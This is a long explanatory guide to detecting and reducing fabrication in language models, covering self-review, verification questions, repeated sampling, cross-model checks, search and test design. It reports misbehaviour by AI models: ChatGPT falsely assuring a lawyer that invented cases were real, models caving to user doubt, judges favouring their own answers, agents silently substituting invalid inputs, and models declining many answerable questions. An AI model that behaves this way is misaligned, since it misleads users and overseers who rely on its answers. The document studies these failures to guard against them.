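One possible solution is to review only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained small classifiers to select these answers using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5 7B on BoolQ, reviewing everything cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective review raised it to 86.0%. For another Qwen model on Corr2Cause, reviewing everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but selective review produced none of that gain. Zhang describes these results as exploratory, and the classifiers' test questions may have overlapped with those used to build them.

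Reasoning models do some checking in their working, but they seem to be much better at recovering from planted errors than from their own. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic mistakes into the working of three DeepSeek-R1 versions. The final answer was right on 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems even though the working still contained the mistake. Without planted mistakes, the smallest version's working led to a wrong conclusion on 17.5% of problems, and its final answer was right on only about one in nine of those. Testing with planted errors could therefore make a model's self-review look far better than it is.

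### Why invented facts are harder to repair

Nearly all of the evidence so far concerns reasoning. A model that multiplies two numbers wrongly may succeed on a second attempt because the question still contains everything it needs, but rereading an answer won't supply a birthday the model doesn't know. Models also sometimes fail to recall facts they can recognize, as GPT-4o did with the names of scientific papers' authors. A review could in principle recover some of these facts, but asking again rarely seems to do so.

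In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested this on small open models with short factual questions. The main experiment followed 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5 7B had kept after being asked once to answer again.

| What happened next | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|
| More requests to answer again, up to the fifth turn | 2 of 81 |
| The same question in a new chat | 0 of 81 |
| An option to decline | 0 of 81 |
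| The user stated the correct answer | 75% to 95%, depending on the wording |

In follow-up tests on four models, every method corrected less than 15% of such errors unless the message contained an answer. The models could use the right answer when the message included it, but that doesn't help users who don't already know the answer.

Giving the model the option to decline could remove wrong answers but not correct them. Qwen declined 94% of the questions it had persistently answered wrongly, but also 62% of those it had answered correctly both times. At those rates, a model with 80% accuracy would withdraw about 19 wrong answers and 50 right ones per 100 questions. That is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer matters more than about 2.6 times as much as keeping a right one.

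Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *HalluClean*, found a similar gap between removing a fabrication and replacing it with the truth. Their method has four steps:

1. Ask the model to plan how to check the answer.
2. Have it carry out the plan and show its reasoning.
3. Ask for a yes-or-no verdict on whether the answer contains a fabrication.
4. If it does, ask for a revision based on that reasoning.

The tests used collections of answers with known fabrications. In question answering, asking GPT-3.5 whether an answer contained a fabrication, then having it revise the ones it flagged, removed 20.5% of fabrications, while the four steps removed 72.5%. However, only 25.5% of the revisions were close enough to the correct answer to be acceptable. In the rest, the model either changed nothing or replaced the fabrication with something still incorrect.

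On summaries, by contrast, the four steps removed 59.5% of fabrications, and 59% of the revisions were acceptable. The model had the source document for this task, so it could find the right detail there. The gap between the two tasks may be smaller than it looks, though, because the study evaluated revisions by their similarity to a reference text, and a summary with one wrong detail is already similar to the correct version.

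The structured review also wrongly flagged more of the sound answers, about 38% compared with about 2% for the direct question. These estimates are based on the published scores and assume that half of the test answers were sound. The direct question, however, missed four in five fabrications.

### False reassurance

A model that invents a source can also confirm that the source is real when asked to check it. *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023) describes how Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to find precedents for a client suing an airline over a knee injury. ChatGPT made up several court decisions, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and Schwartz's colleague signed and filed a document that cited them.

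Schwartz asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case" and "Are the other cases you provided fake". It replied that the cases were real and were in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. It is unclear when he asked. His first statement suggested that ChatGPT's answers had reassured him before he submitted the cases. He later said he had asked only after the court threatened sanctions, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion that ChatGPT was unreliable. Judge Castel found that these shifting accounts undermined his credibility, and sanctioned both lawyers and their firm.

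Under either account, ChatGPT's reply was worthless as evidence that the cases were real. It had no access to a legal database that could have contradicted its earlier answer, and earlier messages had already described the cases as real. Schwartz had better evidence from his own failed search for *Varghese*, but he assumed the case might be unpublished or hard to access.

A more specific review might have raised doubts. The invented decision begins with a woman suing over the death of George Varghese, then turns into a claim by Anish Varghese, who couldn't board an overbooked flight. A model asked to list the parties and compare them from page to page could notice this without knowing any law. It still couldn't establish whether the case existed, even if it found no contradictions, since a fabrication can be consistent. Looking up the citation did establish this, because it led to a different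 case.

### Giving way when the user expresses doubt

A model can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a right answer because the user sounds doubtful. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?", and accuracy fell by 17% on average.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) found a weaker effect. Six models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. The models changed 4% to 11% of their judgments when the user asked "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer", and 15% to 34% when the user claimed the opposite of the model's answer.

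Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 percentage points after the user disagreed. The paper's counts of changed answers imply a drop about twice that size, so the exact figure is doubtful, but accuracy fell by either measure. The task was very hard, and some models initially did little better than chance. Models may change their answers less often when they have better grounds for them. The models tested are also no longer current.

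Tran tested the effect of expressing doubt separately from the effect of suggesting an answer. Telling a model "I think that's wrong" made it waver on some right answers but correct almost no wrong ones. Suggesting a plausible wrong answer moved many right answers towards it. A user who suspects an error should therefore keep their own guess out of the question. "Which clause gives the notice period?" is safer than "Isn't it three months?" because the model has to point to something the user can check.

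For the same reason, whether the model changes its answer is not evidence either way about the first one. If it changes its answer about the notice period, the user has two possible answers and should check the lease.

### When a review is worth using

Reviews work best when the model can see everything it needs to judge the answer. A review of the school summary could check that every sentence cites a row, that each average matches the figures in the table, and that the text covers all nine studies. These requirements belong in the original prompt too, given what happened in the task with 20 to 30 words. If a program can check a rule, such as a word limit or a date format, it will do so more reliably than the model and without making the answer worse.

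A review can also help a person decide which claims to check first. Suppose an answer contains 100 claims from memory, 10 of them fabricated. At the rates calculated from Zhao and Zhang's scores, a structured review would flag about 7 of the fabrications and 34 sound claims. A person who checked only the flagged claims would check 41 instead of 100 and miss 3 fabrications. The direct question would flag only about 4 claims but miss 8 of the 10 fabrications. These rates are only a rough guide because they come from an old model and short answers. False alarms do little harm when a person looks up each flagged claim, but a model that revised the text itself might replace some of the 34 sound claims with errors.

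The model's review should list every flagged claim with a reason and leave the original text unchanged. If nobody can check the flags and a wrong answer would be harmful, removing a flagged claim is safer than letting the model replace it from memory. This would also remove many correct claims, so it may be better to add something the first answer lacked, such as a search, another model, or verification questions answered separately.

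## Checking an answer independently of the model's first attempt

When a model reviews its own answer, it can see any mistake it made and draws on the same memory that produced it. An *independent check* is made without the first answer's reasoning or with outside evidence. The same model can answer again without seeing the draft, a different model can answer, or a person or program can look the fact up. A check's accuracy alone is a poor guide to its value, because the check helps only to the extent that it doesn't repeat the first answer's mistakes.

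Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. Two checks answer the same 100 questions, and each also gets 20 wrong. The first check's errors are independent of the model's, while the second is wrong on 15 of the 20 questions the model got wrong. The table assumes that when the model and the check are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer.

| | Independent mistakes | Mostly shared mistakes |
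|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the check contradicts | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Right answers the check contradicts | 16 of 80 | 5 of 80 |
| Answers the check agrees with | 68 | 90 |
| Share of those that are right | 94% | 83% |

The check with shared mistakes agrees with the model more often, which looks reassuring, but it lets through 15 wrong answers instead of 4.

### Verification questions answered without the draft

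Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, proposed a check that needs only the original model:

1. The model drafts an answer.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the draft's facts.
3. It answers each question in a separate request that doesn't contain the draft.
4. It compares these answers with the draft and revises it.

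In the paper's example, ChatGPT listed politicians born in New York, including Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg. When asked where each was born, it answered Chicago, New York and Boston, so the revised list kept Trump and dropped the other two. The model could supply the right birthplaces but hadn't used them when it wrote the list. The main experiments showed the same gap in Llama 65B, an older open model. Only about 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly.

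The researchers also had Llama 65B write short biographies, and tested whether hiding the draft from the model makes a difference. A program used reference texts to measure the share of facts in the biographies that those texts supported. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Version | Facts supported | Facts per biography | Unsupported facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 55.9% | 16.6 | 7.3 |
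| Questions and answers in one prompt, with the draft | 60.8% | 12.8 | 5.0 |
| Each question answered separately | 63.7% | 11.7 | 4.2 |
| Answered separately, then compared one by one | 71.4% | 12.3 | 3.5 |

The last version removed about half of the unsupported facts but only about half of one supported fact per biography. Hiding the draft raised the score by 3 points and the explicit comparison added nearly 8, so independence accounts for only part of the gain. On lists of people born in a given city, the best version reduced wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per list, but correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38.

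Open questions, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", are also safer than yes-or-no questions, such as "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" On another set of lists, 22% of the final entries were right when the model wrote open questions, compared with 19% when it wrote yes-or-no questions. In some examples, ChatGPT agreed with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

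A verification question also has to ask about the same fact as the draft, and the one in the paper's own example doesn't. The draft says the United States annexed Texas in 1845. The question asks when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the paper treats the answer, 1836, as inconsistent with the draft. Both dates are correct, but for different events. An instruction like "For each fact in the draft, write a question whose answer is that fact, without giving the answer away" can reduce such false alarms. The comparison prompt should also allow the reply "These are different facts."

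These results are now mainly of historical interest. Apparently no one has published a test of the original prompts on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The gain could well be smaller on current models, because they contain more factual knowledge than Llama 65B did and reasoning models already do some checking as they work through a problem.

Later work has changed the method instead of repeating the test. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to draft an answer, ask and answer a probing question about it, judge whether the two are consistent, and then answer or decline. This cut fabrication rates by 9.7% to 53.3%, depending on the model, but also reduced recall by 0.4% to 5.7%. The result supports the sequence of steps but doesn't show what a prompt could achieve without the training. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented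 Generation* (2026) describes a system that answers the verification questions from documents. It fetches more documents when its confidence in an answer is low, and flags for the user any claim it can't verify. The check is far more independent because the second answer no longer has to come from the model's memory.

### Asking again and comparing

A simpler method is to ask the same question several times in separate chats and compare the answers, as Anthropic's guide also suggests. Kalai and colleagues' agreement check, which needs only two answers, sharply reduced wrong answers on short factual questions. Longer answers are harder to compare because two accurate biographies of the same person, for example, can mention different facts.

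Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, solved this by checking one sentence at a time. The model writes a passage, then writes 20 more in response to the same request. For each sentence in the original, a model reads each of the new passages and answers yes or no to whether the passage supports the sentence. The sentence's score is:

score = passages that don't support the sentence ÷ all new passages

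If 15 of the 20 passages don't support a sentence, it scores 0.75 and deserves a check.

The researchers tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. When ChatGPT compared each sentence with 20 new passages, the average score of a passage had a correlation of 0.78 with the annotators' ratings, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only four new passages, the correlation was still 0.76, so four would be enough for most users. It rose to 0.86 when ChatGPT instead compared each sentence with the opening of the real Wikipedia article.

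Asking a model the same question several times can also expose invented references. Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, asked models for existing works on 200 computer science topics. GPT-4 made up 47% of its 1,000 titles. The researchers then asked the models in three separate sessions who wrote each work. A model that knows a paper should name the same authors each time, while invented authors should vary.

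GPT-4's answers about who wrote a work agreed with each other more for the real title than for the invented one in about 88% of randomly chosen pairs. Asking GPT-4 directly ten times whether the work existed did about as well. For ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, asking who wrote the work did better than asking whether it existed. Combining both kinds of question worked best for every model.

Three answers can still mislead, as these cases show. The first comes from the birthday test described earlier, and the others from GPT-4's invented titles.

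| Request | Three answers | The truth |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Kalai's birthday | Three different dates | All three dates were wrong |
| Authors of *Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization* | John Tukey in two of the three | No such work exists, but Tukey wrote *Exploratory Data Analysis* |
| Authors of *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* | Hillier and Lieberman every time | No such book exists, but they wrote *Introduction to Operations Research* |

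Three different birthdays can't all be right, so disagreement between attempts is a good reason to distrust an answer. Disagreement doesn't prove that a reference is invented, because a model may recall a real paper's title but not its authors. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman three times because the invented title resembles their real one, and a fourth attempt would probably have produced the same names.

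Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly every time, guesses differently each time on 30, and gives the same false answer every time to the other 10. Repeating the questions reveals the 30 guesses because their answers vary. Of the 70 consistent answers, 60 are right, or 86%. Asking 20 times instead of three doesn't change that figure, because the model gives the same 10 false answers each time.

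On hard questions, the figure can be much lower. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, drew 50 answers at a time to questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, and from a mathematics competition. On GPQA, the answers agreed strongly in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller, exploratory check, Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 showed similar overconfidence. Everyday questions are much easier than the ones tested here.

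An error that a model repeats consistently can also do more harm than a guess. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave two versions of Llama 3 8B a question about a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease. When they shuffled the answer options, one version kept changing its choice, which would at least have warned a careful user. The other always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

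Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 older models and found that a SelfCheckGPT-style score differed significantly between right and wrong answers on two of the three main question sets. Their conclusion that methods like SelfCheckGPT detect consistency and not correctness is therefore a little too strong. The exception was the third set, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Most of the models' errors there stayed the same however the researchers arranged the prompt, so comparing repeated answers is least useful for popular myths.

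Changing the prompt slightly between attempts makes comparing the answers a stricter test. On a set of medical questions, shuffling the options made Llama 2 13B Chat change its answer to about 60% of the questions, although its overall accuracy barely moved. Someone who repeats the identical prompt could miss some of the model's guessing.

### Using a different model

A model from another company has had different training and makes somewhat different mistakes, but the two models' wrong answers still match more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this overlap in over 350 models. On multiple-choice questions with four options, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On a second collection of questions,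 most of which had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The most accurate model available may therefore be a less independent reviewer than a weaker one.

Suppose the first model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and the second also gets 12 of those 20 wrong. If their wrong answers matched only by chance, the models would agree on about 4 wrong answers. At the 60% rate, they would agree on about 7. The second model still exposes the other 13 errors, but a user who assumed the models were independent would put too much trust in the answers they agree on.

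Some of the measured overlap may come from the test format. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found that the largest part of the pattern across models came from a preference for certain answer letters, unrelated to knowledge. It recommends rotating the options and counting a question as correct only if the model gets it right in every rotation. In the same study, agreement with two larger models flagged Qwen2.5 7B's errors better than 100 of its own repeated answers did, though the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the data.

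Other recent measurements show substantial overlap in models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models gave the same wrong answer to 172 of 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, or about 6%, though identical errors are more likely on such questions because each has only one wrong answer.

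Agreement between models is more trustworthy in mathematics. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never agreed on a wrong answer across 530 mathematics problems, but they did on 6 of 198 GPQA questions. These six errors came more from shared habits than from invention. In one, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram. In another, they all made the same mistake in setting up a calculation and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

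Habits that models share can also hide an ambiguity in the question. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, asked GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 who the bell ringer of Notre Dame is. All three confidently said Quasimodo, a character in Victor Hugo's novel, though the question doesn't mention the novel and the cathedral has had real bell ringers. The models come from three different companies, but they agreed because Quasimodo and the cathedral appear together so often in writing.

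### When the second model judges the first answer

The second model can answer the question itself or judge the first model's answer, though judging is less independent. Kim and colleagues found that when one model marks another's answers by comparing them with its own, it marks shared mistakes as correct and marks right answers as wrong when its own answer is wrong. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. Where possible, a reviewer should therefore be at least as good at the task as the model it reviews.

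Judges also favor answers like their own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how a model ranked its own answer to a medical question with how outside models ranked the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside models did. Comparing rankings of the same answer helps separate bias from quality, since a judge might prefer its own family's answers simply because they are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses.

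In the medical study, removing the scoring guide didn't weaken the preference. Showing the judges who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers no real protection. This bias matters most when a program asks a model to choose between its own answer and another's. A model from a company whose models wrote neither answer is a better judge, though it may still favor the answer that resembles what it would have written.

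The most direct test of a second reviewer, in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), used 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) generated by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7%.

The pair didn't significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone, so some of the apparent gain from using a different model may come from using a better reviewer. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better than Claude reviewing its own work. Song also discloses that many records of Claude's reviews lack the raw output, so the comparison needs repeating.

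Opening a fresh session did little by itself. Claude's review score, which combines errors found with false alarms, was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original conversation, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewer had the full draft in both cases. Giving a second model the original question without the first answer, then comparing the two answers, is probably more useful. If the task is too long to repeat, the second model can answer separate verification questions about the draft.

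### Search, databases and running code

Outside evidence can expose a falsehood that every model repeats. For references, the lookup can be very simple. Agrawal and colleagues searched the web for the exact title of each reference and labeled it as invented if nothing came up. On a sample of 100 titles from GPT-4, these labels matched those of each of four computer scientists in at least 99 cases.

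The search has to use the whole title. Many invented titles were blends of real ones. One, on access control "in Cloud Computing", closely resembles a real title on "Grid Computing", so a loose search would find the real paper and seem to confirm the fake. An invented title can also appear online after someone has cited it, so a publisher's or library's record is better evidence than a mention on a web page.

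For other facts, it helps to search for the answer itself as well as for confirmation of the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues tested their small consistency program on summaries and also on short answers, which it checked against knowledge retrieved from sources such as Wikipedia. They built on a method that pairs an open search, such as "Who composed the score for Star Wars?", with one that tests the model's claim, such as "Did Joy Williams compose the score for Star Wars?" On 1,000 test questions, the program alone caught 67% of the false answers. A version with an extra check caught 79% and accepted about 86% of the correct ones. The program took minutes, while a language model took three hours for the same judgments.

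The right check for a calculation is to run code. If the school summary gives an average of 30 extra minutes of sleep across nine studies, a one-line program can confirm the average from the table. It can't confirm that the nine figures are right or that averaging them makes sense. In the problem about revolutions, code based on the models' setup would also have printed 2,500. Similarly, tests written by the same model may contain the same misunderstanding as the code.

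### How much search helps

The ideal experiment would ask a current model the same questions with and without search. The available comparisons are older or less direct, so they are better evidence of the kind of improvement to expect than of its size.

Ganesh and colleagues ran the closest comparison, using small, older models and questions based on Wikipedia. Adding a Wikipedia search increased the share of questions that the models answered correctly in every wording tested. But the models also began giving varying answers to some questions they had consistently answered wrongly. The search returned different articles for different wordings of a question. Searching again with another wording is an easy way to check whether an answer depends on which page came up.

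In Dhuliawala and colleagues' biography test, the sources supported 61.6% of the facts from Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, and 58.7% of those from ChatGPT without search. The two systems also differ in other ways, so search may not explain the gap. Llama 65B, using separate verification questions and no search, scored higher than both, at 71.4%. Perplexity still did best on very rare facts, where a model's memory helps least.

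Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models without web access. Only about half of the legal rules the models cited were correct, and the others were the wrong rule or didn't exist. Specialist legal research tools have an advantage because they search a legal database, but Manrique and colleagues cite earlier American research in which Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research still answered 17% to 33% of questions wrongly.

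Some of the remaining errors come from the sources. A page can be outdated or wrong, and several pages that copied the same claim amount to one source, so sources should also be independent of each other. Two studies with separate data are better evidence than ten articles about one of them. A model might also cite a search result that another model fabricated.

The model can also misread a reliable page, so the quotation checks described earlier are as necessary after a web search as with a supplied document. When the search finds nothing, the result should be "not confirmed", since many true facts have never been published online.

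### Comparing the four checks

The table assumes an answer with ten separate facts and leaves out the request that produced it.

| Check | Extra requests | Catches best | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate verification questions | 22: one to write them, ten to answer, ten to compare, one to revise | Facts the model gets right when asked about them alone | False facts the model repeats |
| Four more attempts by the same model | 8 to compare whole answers, or 44 to compare fact by fact | Guesses that change between attempts | Falsehoods that come out the same each time |
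| A different model | 2: one to answer, one to compare | Mistakes peculiar to the first model | Misconceptions and habits that models share |
| Outside evidence | 10 searches and 10 requests to read the results | Inventions, even those that every model repeats | Errors in the source, misread pages, unpublished facts |

Verification questions and lookups are based on the draft, so they can't reveal what the draft left out. A new attempt or a different model might include the missing point, but the comparison will reveal the omission only if it also covers points that are in the new answer and not in the draft.

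The most independent check can cost less than questioning the model. At 2023 prices, Agrawal and colleagues paid about 2.5 cents to search for each title and about 7 cents to put all their questions about it to GPT-4, whose answers were much less reliable than the search.

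## Combining the methods and testing them on one's own task

Few tasks justify using every method, and some methods cancel the benefits of others. Which ones to use depends mostly on where the correct answer can be found and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### Choosing methods for a task

1. Find out whether a reliable source holds the answer. If so, supply it or let the model search for it. A question the model would have answered from memory then becomes a question about a document, which is easier to check.
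2. Estimate the penalty L, the number of right answers it takes to make up for one wrong one.
3. Find the task in the table and apply the methods in the middle column, in order.
4. Test the result on real questions. If errors still cost too much, add the methods in the last column one at a time.

| Task | Methods, in order | Additions when errors are costly |
|---|---|---|
| Fact from memory | Exit option; stated threshold, if the model responds to it | Two separate attempts, withholding answers that disagree; a lookup of every fact someone will act on |
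| Question about a document | Exit option that names what may be missing; quotations before the answer; a program that searches for each quotation | A separate check that each quotation supports its claim; a person who looks for missed exceptions |
| Long report | Separate steps for finding, extracting and writing; a lookup of every source; a quotation for every figure | A person who approves the sources and compares the draft with the extracted facts |
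| Agent with tools | Permission to stop and ask; a record of whether each lookup worked; a program's check after each step | A person's approval before any action that is hard to undo, such as a payment |

Nobody has tested these exact sequences. They follow from the evidence for each method and run roughly from cheap to expensive.

The time needed to fix an error also indicates when to stop adding checks. In the lease example, a wrong answer took an hour to sort out. A check that takes two minutes per answer takes 200 minutes per 100 answers. It is worth doing if it catches five wrong answers, which saves 300 minutes, but not if it catches only three, which saves 180.

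### Combinations that help or interfere

An exit option and required quotations work well together. *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence* (2026) describes a system for tax documents that ties each claim to a retrieved passage and declines to answer when the evidence is too weak. The system declined most often when the passages matched the question poorly. Without the exit option, a model that has to quote might use one of those passages.

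A review step can interfere with an exit option. For example, the extraction step may correctly return null for the deposit because the lease gives no figure. If the next prompt says "complete and correct this table", the reviewing model may enter one month's rent, a typical deposit. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes the same pressure in a request for every field's value, and detects it with a second request for only the values that stand out in the document. A field that has a value in the first response but not in the second gets a lower confidence score.

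Reviews can also delete good values. In *A Large-Scale, Cross-Disciplinary Corpus of Systematic Reviews* (2026), the first step often found the right information in a paper, and later verification steps then blanked it. A review prompt can guard against both problems:

> Fill a blank only if you can quote the passage that gives the value. Remove a value only if you can name the check it failed. Keep the original entry beside any change.

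A blank should also come with a reason. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) labels each piece of required evidence as found, searched for but not found, not retrieved because the lookup failed, or out of date. Without these labels, a later step might treat a database timeout as evidence that a facility has no capacity.

Agents need a firmer safeguard. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) examined logs in which some agents noted that an input was missing but continued with an invalid substitute, so later steps did correct calculations on the wrong number. This is another reason to have the program, not the agent, stop the work when an input is missing.

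### An instruction, a gate, or both

In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, Angelina Hintsanen compared four set-ups: no instruction, a system prompt telling the model to abstain when evidence is insufficient, a gate, and both together. The gate is a program that blocks poorly supported answers. It calculates:

S = 1 − (A + P + C) / 3

A is the share of three answers that agree, P is how closely the answer matches the answer to a reworded question, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

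The main test had 50 questions, ten of each of five types. In four of the types, the supplied text either answered the question, lacked the answer, contained two conflicting answers, or covered the topic without answering the question. In the fifth, the question had no answer but the prompt demanded a confident one. The table shows the share of the 50 questions that each model got wrong or answered when it should have declined.

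| Model | No instruction | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero rates required both methods, but the table doesn't support this. The instruction alone reached 0% in two models, and in the third, adding the gate removed one error out of three. With the combination, as with the instruction alone, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions. With the gate alone, they declined none of these, but both models answered seven of the ten questions with conflicting sources. A model that consistently picks one side scores well on all three measures.

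Another test used 100 questions with no supplied text and counted every answer as a failure, even if it was true. The table shows how often each set-up declined to answer.

| Model | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 100% | 100% |

The gate made up for GPT-3.5's failure to follow the instruction, but the formula nearly guaranteed this. With no text, C is zero, so an answer passes only if A + P is at least 1.35. If the three answers all differ, A is one third and no answer can pass. The gate blocked true answers along with false ones.

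The combination takes about 22 requests per question. All three models are old and come from one company. With ten questions of each type, one question changes a rate by ten percentage points. The results are a reason to start with the instruction and add a gate only if the model ignores it.

### Five procedures at an industrial company

In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tested five procedures meant to make a model's output more consistent at Trane Technologies, a heating and cooling company. They ran each procedure 100 times on one fixed prompt. GPT-5-chat wrote the answers and judged whether each was better or worse than its answer without the procedure.

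| Procedure | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer again until two successive answers are similar | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Extract the facts from the request, then write from them | 34% | 25% | 41% |
| Give four parts of the task to four separate agents | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Add explanations to the sensor data | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Add a glossary of technical abbreviations | 77% | 22% | 1% |

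Splitting the task into extraction and writing made the results worse overall. The writing step did not receive the original request, so its project plans left out items such as monitoring, documentation and security. When the researchers included the request as a checklist, 8 of 10 results were better. With only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, but even the low end is above the original 34%.

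Adding explanations to the sensor data worked best. A raw record might give only a valve's code and the number 100. The expanded record adds that it is a chilled water valve with a normal range of 20% to 80%, which the model would otherwise have to guess. However, only the first two procedures in the table used the same task, so the results don't support a ranking of all five.

The judge may also have favored longer answers or its own style. A person reviewed 20 of the sensor results and agreed that they were better, but found the judge too lenient about wordiness. Repeating one prompt 100 times measures how much the answers vary on that prompt, but gives little evidence about other prompts. The judge compared overall quality and didn't count fabrications.

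The researchers also replaced the repeated answers with a review that had to name exactly three flaws. All ten results were better, though requiring a set number can lead a model to invent flaws.

### What "zero hallucination" can mean

*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a six-layer system that answers from approved documents, follows a fixed workflow, checks each output in several ways, declines when support is weak, logs every step, and monitors quality over time. The researchers work for FlowX.AI, which has a product of this kind. The paper is a design proposal, and the insurer in its main example is hypothetical.

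The title can't mean that the model never fabricates or that no fabrication reaches the user, because the researchers say that any model can fabricate and accept that some fabrications will get through. They promise that none will do so "unseen, unflagged, or uncorrected", but a fabrication that passes every check is unseen. A program can provide a narrower guarantee by blocking any value that doesn't appear in the source, though a value that does appear there could still be the wrong one for the question or come from an outdated document.

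Combining checks catches more fabrications when the checks miss different ones. Three checks that each miss 10% of fabrications let 0.1% through if their misses are independent, but 10% if they all miss the same ones. Each added check can also withhold good answers. If each of the three wrongly withholds 5% of good answers, independently of the others, about 86% (0.95³) reach the user.

Răduță and colleagues tested two kinds of check on 2,700 responses from older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. One was a simplified program that matches an answer's details to the source. They measured the effect of withholding the half of the responses with the weakest match.

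| Per 100 responses | Release everything | Release the better-supported half |
|---|---|---|
| Without fabrications | 65 | 38 |
| With fabrications | 35 | 12 |
| Withheld | 0 | 50 |

Almost a quarter of the released responses still contained a fabrication. In randomly chosen pairs of one response with a fabrication and one without, the program gave the response with the fabrication a worse score 64% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, did so 85% of the time. Averaging the two scores gave 84%, so including the program's score didn't help on this measure, though it helped slightly on another. The researchers suggest weighting the checks by their strength, or declining to answer when either one flags a response.

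### Setting up a test

A small test on one's own leases or customer questions can show how a method will perform on them, which none of these studies can do. The test needs no special software.

1. Collect about 150 real questions and have someone establish the right answers.
2. Add about 50 that have no answer, for example by removing the relevant passage or changing a premise.
3. Write the grading rules before looking at any output.
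4. Set aside a third of the questions, and don't look at them while improving the prompt. Use them for the final comparison.
5. Run every question in a new chat with and without the method, keeping the model and settings the same. Hide from the grader which version produced each answer.
6. Count right, wrong and declined answers separately.

With 200 questions, the final comparison would cover only about 67, so anyone expecting a modest improvement should collect more.

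Grading rules matter most for replies that neither clearly answer nor clearly decline.

| Response | Grade |
|---|---|
| Corrects a false premise or asks for a missing fact | Declined |
| Answers an unanswerable question without a clear caveat | Wrong |
| An agent acts, then mentions a concern | Wrong |
| Leaves a field empty when the document has no value for it | Right |
| Output that can't be read | Counted separately |
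| System error, such as a lost connection | Run again |

Several of these rules come from published tests. Kirichenko and colleagues' grading prompt counts a direct answer as declining only if it expresses enough doubt. *AgentAbstain* (2026) excludes both system errors and warnings that come after the action. *ExtractBench* gives credit for fields correctly left empty. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) counts its own method's unreadable output separately from deliberate refusals, so that formatting errors aren't mistaken for caution.

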